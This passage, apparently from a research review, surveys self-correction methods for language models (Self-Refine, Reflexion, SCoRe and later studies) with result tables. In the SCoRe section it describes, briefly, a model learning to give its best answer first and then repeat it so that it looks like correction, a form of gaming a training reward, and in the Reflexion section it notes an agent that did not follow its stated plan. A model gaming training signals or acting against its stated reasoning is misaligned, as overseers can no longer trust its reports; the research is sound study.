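A mistake in a maths solution may affect only one line, and the rest of the reasoning can still look consistent. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about 25% of its answers were wrong. Even if it criticised only wrong answers, it must have approved at least three-quarters of them.

The researchers then tried oracle feedback, revising an answer only when it was known to be wrong. Madaan and colleagues describe the resulting gains as more than 5 points, but their appendix gives smaller ones:

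| Model | First answer (%) | Self-Refine (%) | Self-Refine with oracle feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 68.9 |
| ChatGPT | 74.8 | 75.0 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 |

Knowing which answers were wrong helped GPT-3.5 most. It helped ChatGPT much less, and ChatGPT still failed to fix most of its wrong answers, so detecting errors was not the only difficulty. Oracle feedback also prevents a model from changing right answers to wrong ones, but it isn't available when nobody knows the answer.

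Self-Refine did better on some reasoning tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult test questions, including questions about dates, which require both everyday knowledge and logic. The largest gains came on tasks such as including 30 given words in a sentence, where the faults are visible in the text and the model can find them by comparing the draft with the request.

### How much the feedback contributed

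To test the effect of the feedback, Madaan and colleagues replaced it with a generic comment, such as a request to make the code more efficient, or left it out. They used ChatGPT for the code and sentiment tasks and GPT-3.5 for the acronym task.

| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing sentiment | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
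| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Without feedback, the model had no clear instruction about what to change in the review, so it repeated its previous output or made unrelated changes. The score of 0 means that the final reviews were no better than the first drafts. It is stronger evidence that the model needed an instruction than that a critique is valuable.

The generic comment is closer to direct revision as Anthropic tested it. For code, ChatGPT's score was 23.9 before any revision, so generic feedback accounted for 2.1 points of the 3.6-point gain. Specific feedback mattered much more for sentiment. As with the summaries in Scheurer's study, specific comments seem to help most when the standing request doesn't make clear what to do.

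Additional rounds helped by different amounts. The next table gives average scores for the three models after each revision.

| Task | First draft | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing sentiment | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Including the given words | 12.1 | 26.1 | 39.6 | 46.1 |

Most of the improvement in code came from the first revision, as in Anthropic's loop. The sentences kept improving in later rounds, probably because a draft missing a dozen required words gives the model something to add each time.

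An acronym could get worse after it had improved. In one case, the model gave its successive attempts total scores of 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. The second attempt, TACC-SIM, was an improvement because it contained the pronounceable "SIM", which the third, TACCSF, lost. For this task, Self-Refine therefore keeps the highest-scoring attempt instead of the last one. The result depends on how well the model scores its own attempts.

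### Bad feedback and weaker models

The researchers also examined errors in the dialogue task. The feedback was too generic in 30% of their sample, was incorrect in 25%, and gave the wrong score in 10%. When revising, the model ignored useful feedback in 25% of the sample and introduced a new problem in 20%. But in 60%, it wrote a reasonable reply despite poor feedback. Anthropic's model had also revised well after inaccurate critiques.

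Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model with 13 billion parameters, wrote good first drafts but could not reliably follow the prompts for feedback and revision. In one test it had to turn "The food was amazing, I loved it!!" into a very negative review. Its first draft called the food terrible, but it then produced empty feedback, which caused a program error. On another attempt, its revision became a cheerful recommendation of a budget hotel in Las Vegas, and its feedback was that the review was already very positive and needed no more changes, even though the task required a very negative one.

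GPT-4 handled the same example much better, but not perfectly. After its revision called the food "absolutely revolting", its feedback objected to "amazing" and "loved it", which were in the original review but not in the revision.

Vicuna used the same prompts as the OpenAI models and might have done better with prompts written for it. When ChatGPT wrote the feedback and revisions for Vicuna's maths answers, accuracy rose from 24.18% to 40.5%. This is weak evidence that feedback itself helps, since ChatGPT could solve 74.8% of the problems by itself. It did much worse when it started from Vicuna's drafts.

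### The claim to be the only such method

The Self-Refine preprint claimed to be the only method in which a language model gives feedback on its own output and then refines it. The claim is wrong, and the paper cites two earlier works that contradict it. In Constitutional AI, one model wrote the answers, critiques and revisions, and OpenAI's self-critiquing models did the same with summaries.

An appendix to Self-Refine lists related methods and marks OpenAI's feedback as self-generated, which is hard to reconcile with the claim. It describes Constitutional AI as training on automatically produced pairs of critiques and revisions, with a fixed set of criteria. This suggests that the researchers saw training as the main difference, but the description combines two steps. Anthropic's prompted loop of critique and revision had already made the answers less harmful before any finetuning.

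Self-Refine added no training, but its models already had relevant training. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had learned from human feedback to be helpful, as had the model in Anthropic's loop.

The two loops do differ in other ways:

| | Constitutional AI, first stage | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the critique | A principle drawn at random in each round | Qualities chosen for the task |
| Number of rounds | Four | Up to four, with a stopping rule |
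| Earlier work in the next round's input | The latest revision | All drafts and feedback |
| Use of the revisions | Training data for another model | The answer itself |

A claim to wider range would have been easier to defend. Anthropic's loop dealt only with harm, while Self-Refine applied one procedure to tasks as different as code and conversation and prompted the model for feedback on several qualities at once.

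In the same appendix, Self-Refine suggests that Self-Correction may be the closest work to it. The paper objects that Self-Correction trains a separate corrector for each task and does not train a model to write feedback. It also reports that Self-Refine with GPT-3 solved 55.7% of GSM8K problems "with the same settings", compared with 45.9% for Self-Correction.

That comparison favours Self-Refine more than it should. The 45.9% comes from an experiment where Welleck and colleagues applied a corrector with 1.3 billion parameters to the wrong answers of a GPT-3 model that had started at 36.8%. The appendix to *Self-Refine* also gives a score of 52.0% for GPT-3 when it writes its solution as a program, with no revision. If Self-Refine started from there, it added 3.7 points while the small corrector added 9.1, and its higher final score would be due to better first answers. The corrector did,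 however, have the advantage of working only on answers known to be wrong.

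## Reflexion: learning from failed attempts without retraining (March 2023)

Reflexion builds in that advantage, because the model tries again only after a signal that its last attempt failed. It is designed for agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a drawer or searching Wikipedia, and reads what happens next. After a failure, the model writes a short lesson about what went wrong and reads it before attempting the same task again, with no change to its parameters.

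### Three roles and a short memory

Shinn and colleagues divide the work among three roles. The actor attempts the task. The evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a simple rule, a comparison with a known answer, a set of tests or another language model. The self-reflection model reads the record of the attempt, the score and any earlier lessons, then writes a new lesson.

If τₜ is the record of attempt t and mem is the memory, a failed attempt leads to three steps:

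1. Score: rₜ = Mₑ(τₜ)
2. Lesson: srₜ = M_sr(τₜ, rₜ, mem)
3. Memory: mem ← mem + srₜ

The task then restarts with the lessons in the actor's input. This continues until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of attempts. The memory usually holds one to three lessons because models at the time could read only a limited amount of text. When it is full, each new lesson replaces the oldest one.

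In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Shinn and colleagues define the policy as the actor's model together with its memory, so a new lesson changes the policy without changing the model. They call this verbal reinforcement. A bare failure signal after thirty actions doesn't show which action was at fault, and the lesson is supposed to help identify it. They acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to succeed and that it depends on how well the model or a hand-written rule can evaluate an attempt.

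### A pan the agent never picked up

AlfWorld is a set of text-based household tasks in which an agent types commands and reads the results. In one task, the agent has to clean a pan and put it on the countertop. It tries to take the pan from a stove burner, but the pan isn't there, and the game returns "Nothing happens." The agent carries on as if it were holding the pan and tries to clean it in the sink, which produces the same message.

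The evaluator marks the attempt as a failure. The model then writes a lesson saying that it tried to pick up the pan from that burner but the pan was not there. The room resets. With the lesson in its input, the agent takes the pan from a different burner and eventually puts it on the countertop. Shinn and colleagues found that agents without reflection often made this kind of mistake. These agents would take many more actions as if they had the object, and could not work back to where they went wrong.

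A lesson can help even when it misidentifies why the attempt failed. In another published example, the agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picks up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stands, but then walks to desk 2 and tries to use the lamp from there. The agent's lesson is that it should have found the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, it takes the mug first again, but this time it stays at desk 1 to use the lamp and succeeds. The useful part of the lesson was the lamp's location, since the order had not caused the failure.

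### The experiments and their failure signals

The table shows success rates in percent. The AlfWorld and HotPotQA baselines are calculated from the improvements that Shinn and colleagues report.

| Test | What signals failure | Without reflection | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld, household tasks | A rule against repetition and overlong attempts | 75 | 97 |
| HotPotQA, with the relevant passages supplied | Comparison with the correct answer | 61 | 75 |
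| HumanEval, Python programs | Tests the model wrote | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| MBPP, Python programs | Tests the model wrote | 80.1 | 77.1 |

AlfWorld signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has become hopeless. Shinn and colleagues therefore added a rule that ends an attempt if the agent repeats an action and gets the same response more than three times, or takes more than 30 actions. The actor used ReAct, an earlier method in which a model alternates written thoughts with actions.

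With reflection, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks within about a dozen attempts at each. The agent without reflection could also retry on the same terms, but it stopped improving after six or seven attempts, so extra attempts alone don't explain the difference.

HotPotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A program compares the agent's answer with the correct one, and the agent tries again if they don't match. The agent never sees the correct answer, but learning that its own was wrong can help it narrow the options. For example, the agent was asked whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty had been in more bands. It first chose Doherty, which was wrong. On the next attempt it counted seven bands for each man but still chose Craig, which the program accepted. The HotPotQA gains therefore depend on oracle feedback, which comes from checking answers against the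 correct one.

Without reflection, agents that retried the questions they had failed solved none of them. But these agents had no memory of having failed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the lesson in the reflection from the effect of knowing that the first answer was wrong.

A further experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the written lesson. Shinn and colleagues first gave the model the relevant passages and the record of its last attempt, without a lesson. Adding the lesson raised accuracy by another 8 percentage points. This resembles the comparison between direct revision and revision with a critique, and here the critique helped. The test had only 100 questions, though, so the gain was about eight questions.

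### Tests that the model writes itself

HumanEval has 164 short programming problems and scores each program with hidden tests. If the model used those tests to decide when to try again, its score would no longer measure success on a single submission, so Shinn and colleagues had the model write up to six tests of its own. Python runs these tests, and if any fail, the model reflects on the failure and rewrites the program. Only the final version is scored on the hidden tests.

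In one problem, the program receives two strings of parentheses and must decide whether joining them in some order makes every parenthesis match. The first version only checks that there are as many opening parentheses as closing ones. It fails one of the model's tests, and the model writes that the program also needs to consider the order of the parentheses. The next version checks both ways of joining the strings.

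This works only if the tests are good. Programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval, but 16.3% of the time on MBPP, another set of Python problems. The agent therefore stopped with a faulty program more often on MBPP, which probably explains why it did worse there than GPT-4 alone.

Shinn and colleagues also ran Reflexion without the tests and, separately, without the reflection, using 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems translated into the programming language Rust.

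| Method | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60 |
| Tests without reflection | 60 |
| Reflection without tests | 52 |
| Tests and reflection | 68 |

Each gap of 8 points is only four problems, but the pattern indicates that the agent needed both a sign that something was wrong and an explanation to work from. Without tests, it couldn't tell when a program was already right, and it broke some correct programs by continuing to edit them. Tests alone brought no improvement.

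### Detecting a failure and explaining it

In Anthropic's loop and in Self-Refine, the model has to find the fault in its own answer, whereas in Reflexion it usually has to explain a failure that something else has detected. Reflexion's task is easier in one respect, because the model can't approve an attempt that a reliable evaluator has rejected.

The separation is not complete. Shinn and colleagues also tried a language model as the evaluator in AlfWorld, and in programming the model writes the tests, although running them gives it new information. *Verbal RL via Self-Reflection* (Shinn, 2023), the slides for a June 2023 talk, shows GPT-3.5 trying to write a sentence of exactly 11 words. It wrote 10 words, then 12, then 11. It found each mistake by numbering the words, but only when the user asked it to check, even though a word count is much easier to check than most tasks.

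Even when an agent reliably detects that it has failed, its explanation of the failure may be unreliable. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) analysed existing logs of GPT-3.5 using Reflexion on the 134 AlfWorld tasks. Fifty tasks had required at least one lesson. In 16 of these, at least half of the lessons after the first were near-copies of earlier ones, and none of the 121 lessons named the object the task required. One task was to put a cooled mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 lessons were about a tomato and a microwave. The correct task was in the agent's input at the start of every attempt.

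The researchers then reran the 16 tasks without memory. The agent solved two of them on its first attempt. With memory, those two had taken seven and eight attempts, so the lessons had apparently hindered it. It did not solve any of the other 14 within ten attempts.

It is unclear how much harm the lessons did overall, because Dixit and colleagues count none of the 16 tasks as solved under ordinary Reflexion but also report that the tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve. If the agent did eventually solve them, it did so even though its lessons were about the wrong object.

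More specific signals seem to produce better lessons. Memory became repetitive in 32% of the AlfWorld tasks that needed reflection, but in only 17% of the HumanEval problems, where a failed test shows which case went wrong. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the signal may not explain the whole gap.

Dixit and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They had a program extract failed and repeated actions from the AlfWorld record and give them to the model before it wrote its lesson. The share of lessons that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%. But the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks, which suggests most were too hard for GPT-3.5 even with an accurate account of its mistakes.

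On WebShop, a simulated online shop, reflection made almost no difference. Over four attempts at 100 shopping requests, success rose from 33% to 35% with reflection and from 33% to 34% without it. Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment there and attributed many of the failures to the shop's search engine. Dixit and colleagues found in the WebShop logs that, in 56% of the lessons from tasks where memory had become repetitive, the model described the failure, such as clicking on the wrong item, without identifying which requirement the item failed to meet.

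### What changed between March and October 2023

The first version of the paper had a different title, *Reflexion: an autonomous agent with dynamic memory and self-reflection*, and three authors. In *Code for the approach proposed in Reflexion*, Shinn, Labash and Gopinath (2023) described the method as "a simple retry technique" that could improve other approaches. They also reported 88% on HumanEval.

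The March paper concentrated on AlfWorld and HotPotQA and gave the inconclusive WebShop test as a limitation. It mentioned programming only as a possible use, where a failed compilation could serve as the signal. By June, the title had changed to *Language Agents with Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, and Shinn's slides included programming with unit tests. The October version has six authors, sets out the three roles formally, and reports the often-quoted 91% on HumanEval. It also compares Reflexion with Self-Refine, which came out after the first version.

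Shinn's slides cite OpenAI's self-critiquing models as an example of critique methods, so he knew of that work by June. The October paper cites neither that work nor Constitutional AI.

Reflexion also has a different aim from Anthropic's stage. Its experiments measure completed tasks, correct answers and working programs, not whether an agent behaves harmlessly. If the evaluator rewarded success at a harmful task, nothing in the loop would stop an agent from learning to do it better. Shinn and colleagues do suggest that, for safety, people could monitor an agent's reflections to check its intentions before it uses a tool. The mug example is a reason for caution, since the agent did not follow its stated plan.

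### Reflection in agents now

Some developers still use the 2023 design with few changes. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a household agent that combines ReAct with Reflexion and keeps at most three lessons, discarding the oldest first. The evaluator scores the record after every action, and the model writes a new plan if the score is zero. The developers chose this approach partly because it avoids the cost of training a model with reinforcement learning.

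*ReflAct* (Kim and Rhee, 2025) has an agent reflect by continually comparing its current situation with its goal, instead of waiting for an attempt to fail. The agent completed 93.3% of AlfWorld tasks and did better than ReAct with Reflexion added. Reflexion's original 97% is not directly comparable because it includes tasks the agent solved only after repeated attempts.

Recent work also trains models to reflect, although Reflexion was designed to avoid training. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, point out that a model that has accepted a plausible but wrong result from a tool will rarely challenge it in a critique. They had nine models attempt tasks in 557 simulated environments where tools sometimes failed in ways based on 24,510 real error messages. By comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, they extracted 1,170 rules for recovering from mistakes.

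Dong and colleagues turn a failed attempt into training data by returning the environment to the point just before the first mistake and giving the model a relevant rule. They keep the new continuation only if it completes the task, and they remove the rule from the training example, much as Anthropic's stage drops the principle and critique. In another set of examples, a simulated user points out the mistake, and they keep that message in the training data because real users also correct agents. After this training and further reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the earlier reflection methods they tested on tasks requiring many tool calls.

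## Tests of whether models can correct themselves without outside help (2023 to 2026)

Reflexion tries again only after a signal that the last attempt failed. Self-Refine had no such signal, and it barely improved answers to maths problems. In October 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois tested whether intrinsic self-correction could improve reasoning at all. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that it usually made reasoning worse. (The lead author is not the Huang of the earlier study on majority votes.)

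### Taking away the answer key

The researchers chose three question sets on which earlier studies had reported large gains: GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then answered again with the feedback in its input, for up to two rounds of review. In the oracle version, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process once they matched. In the intrinsic version, the model kept or changed its answer without that check.

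The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | First answer | With oracle feedback | Intrinsic, one round | Intrinsic, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
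| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key but was lower after two rounds of self-correction without it. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also got worse, with Llama-2 falling from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review request with these two models. None raised a score, although the smallest loss was one question out of 200.

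Some of the oracle gains could come from guessing rather than self-correction. CommonsenseQA has five options, so a model told that its answer is wrong has four left. Two random guesses among those four would find the right one half the time, which would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. With feedback and the answer key, it reached 89.7%.

In one GSM8K problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days of yogurt cost $75. When asked to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake in the calculation and made a wrong correction. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning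 was correct.

### First prompts that left out part of the task

Huang and colleagues' second objection concerned the first answer. In one of Self-Refine's tasks, a model has to write text that includes up to 30 given words. The original prompt did not make clear that the model had to use all of them, but the feedback step pointed out the missing ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, Self-Refine's correction raised the share of words included from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added a sentence to the first prompt telling the model to include all the words. The first draft then included 81.8% of them, and the correction lowered the share to 75.1%.

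This gain, one of the largest in the Self-Refine paper, came at least partly from telling the model what the task was, which the earlier prompt had not done. Huang and colleagues reran only this task, so the other gains may have different causes.

They also objected to comparisons that ignore how many responses each method uses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% on GSM8K after two rounds of debate, which takes nine responses. A majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

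### Where Constitutional AI's revisions fit

Kamoi and colleagues built their 2024 survey around these objections, asking what information the correction step uses and whether the first answer was the best the model could have given with the same information.

| Category | What helps the correction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Only the model itself | Constitutional AI's revisions, Self-Refine |
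| Fair-asymmetric | Outside information that could not easily have improved the first answer | Reflexion on programming |
| Unfair-asymmetric | Outside information or training that could have improved the first answer | The main corrector of Welleck and colleagues |
| Oracle | The known correct answer | Reflexion on HotpotQA |
| Cross-model | A different model | The same corrector, applied to GPT-3's answers |

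Constitutional AI's revisions count as intrinsic, but Kamoi and colleagues also list them among the studies with unfair settings, because the first prompt did not tell the model to avoid harm. (They cite the paper as an example of direct revision too, although its main loop writes a critique first.)

The objection is sound for tests of whether a model can correct its best effort. It matters less for Anthropic, which wanted to produce training data from a model that readily gave harmful answers. But it does suggest that Anthropic could have used less computation by asking for a harmless answer at the start and finetuning on that, much as in context distillation. Bai and colleagues compared their revisions with first answers written without any such request, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the improvement needed a second attempt.

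In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a prompted model's own feedback improved its best first answers on general tasks. They allowed for exceptions where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check one name at a time. Models could usually revise well when they had reliable feedback, so Kamoi and colleagues identified writing the feedback as the bottleneck. Finetuning helped, but many of the finetuned systems needed more than 100,000 training examples.

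### Why a second look can lower the score

Let p be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

new accuracy = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

Take f = 0.25 and b = 0.05, so that the model fixes a quarter of its mistakes and spoils one right answer in twenty. A model that starts at 90% falls to 88%, because 5% of a large number of right answers is more than 25% of a small number of wrong ones. A model that starts at 66% rises to about 71%. Revision raises accuracy only if

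f / b > p / (1 − p)

A model that starts at 90% accuracy must be at least nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, or self-correction will lower its accuracy. At 66%, it needs to be only about twice as likely. With the values above, self-correction breaks even at a starting accuracy of 83%.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses an equivalent formula and measures both rates for many open-weight models. Two of the results make a neat comparison, because both models fixed 35% of their wrong answers:

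| | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage. The larger model changed right answers to wrong ones far less often but still lost accuracy. The smaller model's gain is somewhat suspect, though, because its first score was much lower than it normally gets on GSM8K. The first prompt may have left it little room to reason.

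Across 29 models, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. Zhang tried five revision prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, while prompts that pushed the model to switch its answer made more correct answers wrong than they fixed.

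One remedy is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict, from the first response alone, whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But on the causal questions, a classifier kept Qwen3-Coder at 56.1%, although revising everything would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory, partly because the records are not enough to confirm for every model that the training and test questions were separate.

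### Whether harm is easier to recognise than a reasoning error

Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning. They accepted that self-correction might make answers safer or change their style, because they thought a model is better at judging whether an answer is inappropriate than at finding a flaw in its own logic. They cited Anthropic's study of moral self-correction as support.

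That study supports the point only indirectly. Ganguli and colleagues put the request for an unbiased answer in the input along with the question, so they tested whether the model could follow an instruction to avoid bias, not whether it could recognise bias in an answer it had already given.

One experiment by Ganguli and colleagues shows the difference more clearly. The model had to fill the gap in sentences such as "The nurse notified the patient that _ shift would be ending in an hour." Without further instruction, its use of female pronouns partly followed the real share of women in each occupation. When the researchers asked it to avoid gender stereotypes and had it reason first, the correlation between the two fell to about zero in the largest model, mainly because it chose "their". When they gave it the employment figures and asked it to match them, the correlation rose almost to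 1. The model could do either on request, and the researchers took no position on which was right.

Even so, they wrote that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's other project, shows the same phenomenon of large models following ethical principles stated in ordinary language. They also suggested finetuning a model on answers it had given under such an instruction, the less compute-intensive method implied by Kamoi's objection.

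Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, tested whether models can recognize toxicity and stereotypes as well as correct them. They had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters correct themselves over several rounds, and the answers improved. On questions about age stereotypes, Mistral-7B's share of unbiased answers rose from 58.6% to 87.0% with an instruction alone, and to 99.3% when it also reasoned. The researchers then showed the model two of its own responses from the same series of corrections and asked which was less toxic. Its corrections had reduced toxicity more often than it identified the less toxic response. For four of six kinds of bias, the model was also worse at naming the stereotyped group when its input included the self-correction text.

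Liu and colleagues concluded that models can correct a response without recognising what was wrong with it. The toxicity test may have been harder than it looks, because Mistral's initial average toxicity score was only 0.053 and two versions of a mild response can be hard to rank. The models were also small, but Anthropic's much larger model had also revised well after inaccurate critiques.

A simpler reason why Anthropic's loop could succeed where maths corrections failed is that its first answers were harmful by design, so p was low and revision had few good answers to spoil. Suppose that only 20% of first answers are harmless, and that revision fixes half of the harmful ones and spoils a tenth of the harmless ones. The harmless share rises to 58%, whereas the same rates would lower a model's accuracy from 90% to 86%. Revision also probably spoils harmless answers less often than correct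 maths answers, since a harmless refusal usually stays harmless when a model rewords it.

### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, took the failures as a reason to train the skill. Their method, SCoRe, came from Google DeepMind. In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, and then received an instruction saying that there might be an error and to correct it if so. Before training, it did badly at this:

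| Training | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Wrong answers fixed (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| Finetuning on successful corrections, as in STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Finetuning on pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

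(The last two columns are calculated from shares of all problems, which is how Kumar and colleagues report them.)

After finetuning on successful corrections, the model also changed answers that were already right. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right made it change very little. Kumar and colleagues identified two causes. The finetuned model makes different mistakes from those in its training data, so training on the old mistakes doesn't help it much in correcting the new ones. It can also learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it, which scores as well in training as real correction. Ordinary reinforcement learning solves only the first problem, by training the model on its own current mistakes.

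SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a correct second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It can't improve its score by answering better the first time, so it has to learn to revise. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second attempt earns a bonus:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If α were 2, changing a wrong answer into a right one would add 2 to the reward, changing a right answer into a wrong one would subtract 2, and leaving the result unchanged would add nothing. The gain from the second attempt fell from 4.4 points to 2.6 without the bonus and to 2.2 without the first stage.

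The often-quoted improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between the original model's loss of 11.2 points and the trained model's gain of 4.4. Most of that improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. On HumanEval's programming problems, revising raised the trained model's accuracy by more, from 52.4% to 64.6%, although the model had trained on a different set of problems.

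Like STaR, SCoRe needs an answer key or a set of tests during training, so it could not have replaced Anthropic's stage without changes. Kumar and colleagues also trained for only one round of correction.

### Second thoughts in reasoning models

Many reasoning models, like DeepSeek's R1-Zero, check their work without being prompted. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this checking achieves. They collected 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, and marked every point where the reasoning reached a possible answer. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

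More than 90% of reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The gains are small, but the 2023 models lost accuracy. The method also misses some self-correction. If a model fixes a mistake partway through a calculation, before reaching any answer, Kang and colleagues count the result as a successful first try.

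Training on solutions with more reflection still helped. Finetuning two models on solutions that went on to a sixth possible answer, instead of stopping at the first, raised accuracy by about 4 points. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better corrections. Prompting may help models correct more errors than they do by default. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) also describes reflection after an answer as mostly shallow, but reports that drawing out fuller reflection fixed 69.3% of cases where self-correction had previously failed.

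### Two studies from 2026

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks where they expected a second look to help. SAT is the type of logic puzzle OpenAI used in its 2022 critique tests, and a model can check a solution clause by clause. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has expert-level questions. Each pair of numbers gives the percentage correct before and after self-correction.

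| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 / 65.0 | 17.0 / 25.7 | 27.8 / 26.5 | 9.5 / 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 / 93.6 | 28.8 / 31.9 | 35.0 / 34.5 | 11.0 / 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 / 92.7 | 35.3 / 47.0 | 39.0 / 42.8 | 13.5 / 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 / 82.9 | 38.2 / 43.4 | 42.0 / 47.8 | 16.5 / 23.5 |
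| Gemini Pro | 97.0 / 100 | 80.9 / 82.3 | 84.0 / 85.1 | 34.2 / 35.4 |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview, except on HLE, where it is Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

Eighteen of the 20 scores rose. The largest gains were on SAT, where the model revised its answer directly without writing a separate critique. Gemini 3 Pro started at 81% on BBEH's open questions and still improved, because it fixed about 9% of its wrong answers and changed only 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

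The HLE gains are less convincing. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose slightly because only 11% of its first answers were right. With accuracy that low, many of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, and the second attempt may have been more guessing.

Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse with self-correction at the word game Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. It replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, whether or not the first clue was good. Across the BBEH tasks, self-correction helped more where checking was easier, with a correlation of 0.65, though two language models rated how easy checking was. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with a majority vote using the same amount of compute. They also left out long-form writing, so their results have little direct bearing on revising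 harmful answers.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) separated noticing an error from fixing it. Three models each attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, and Li then tested them on the ones they got wrong.

| Model | Right at first (%) | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong (%) | Fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4 | 168 | 81.5 | 26.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 148 | 10.1 | 29.1 |
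| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0 | 30 | 56.7 | 16.7 |

Claude 3 Haiku recognised few of its errors but fixed the most, apparently by solving the problem again. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. GPT-3.5's errors were mostly slips in calculation, while DeepSeek's more often came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly. Li's explanation is plausible but rests on very little evidence, because DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed five of them, and the models classified their own errors. Li also writes that hints about where the error was hurt every model, but in the results table DeepSeek's correction rate rose from 16.7% to 26.7% with hints.

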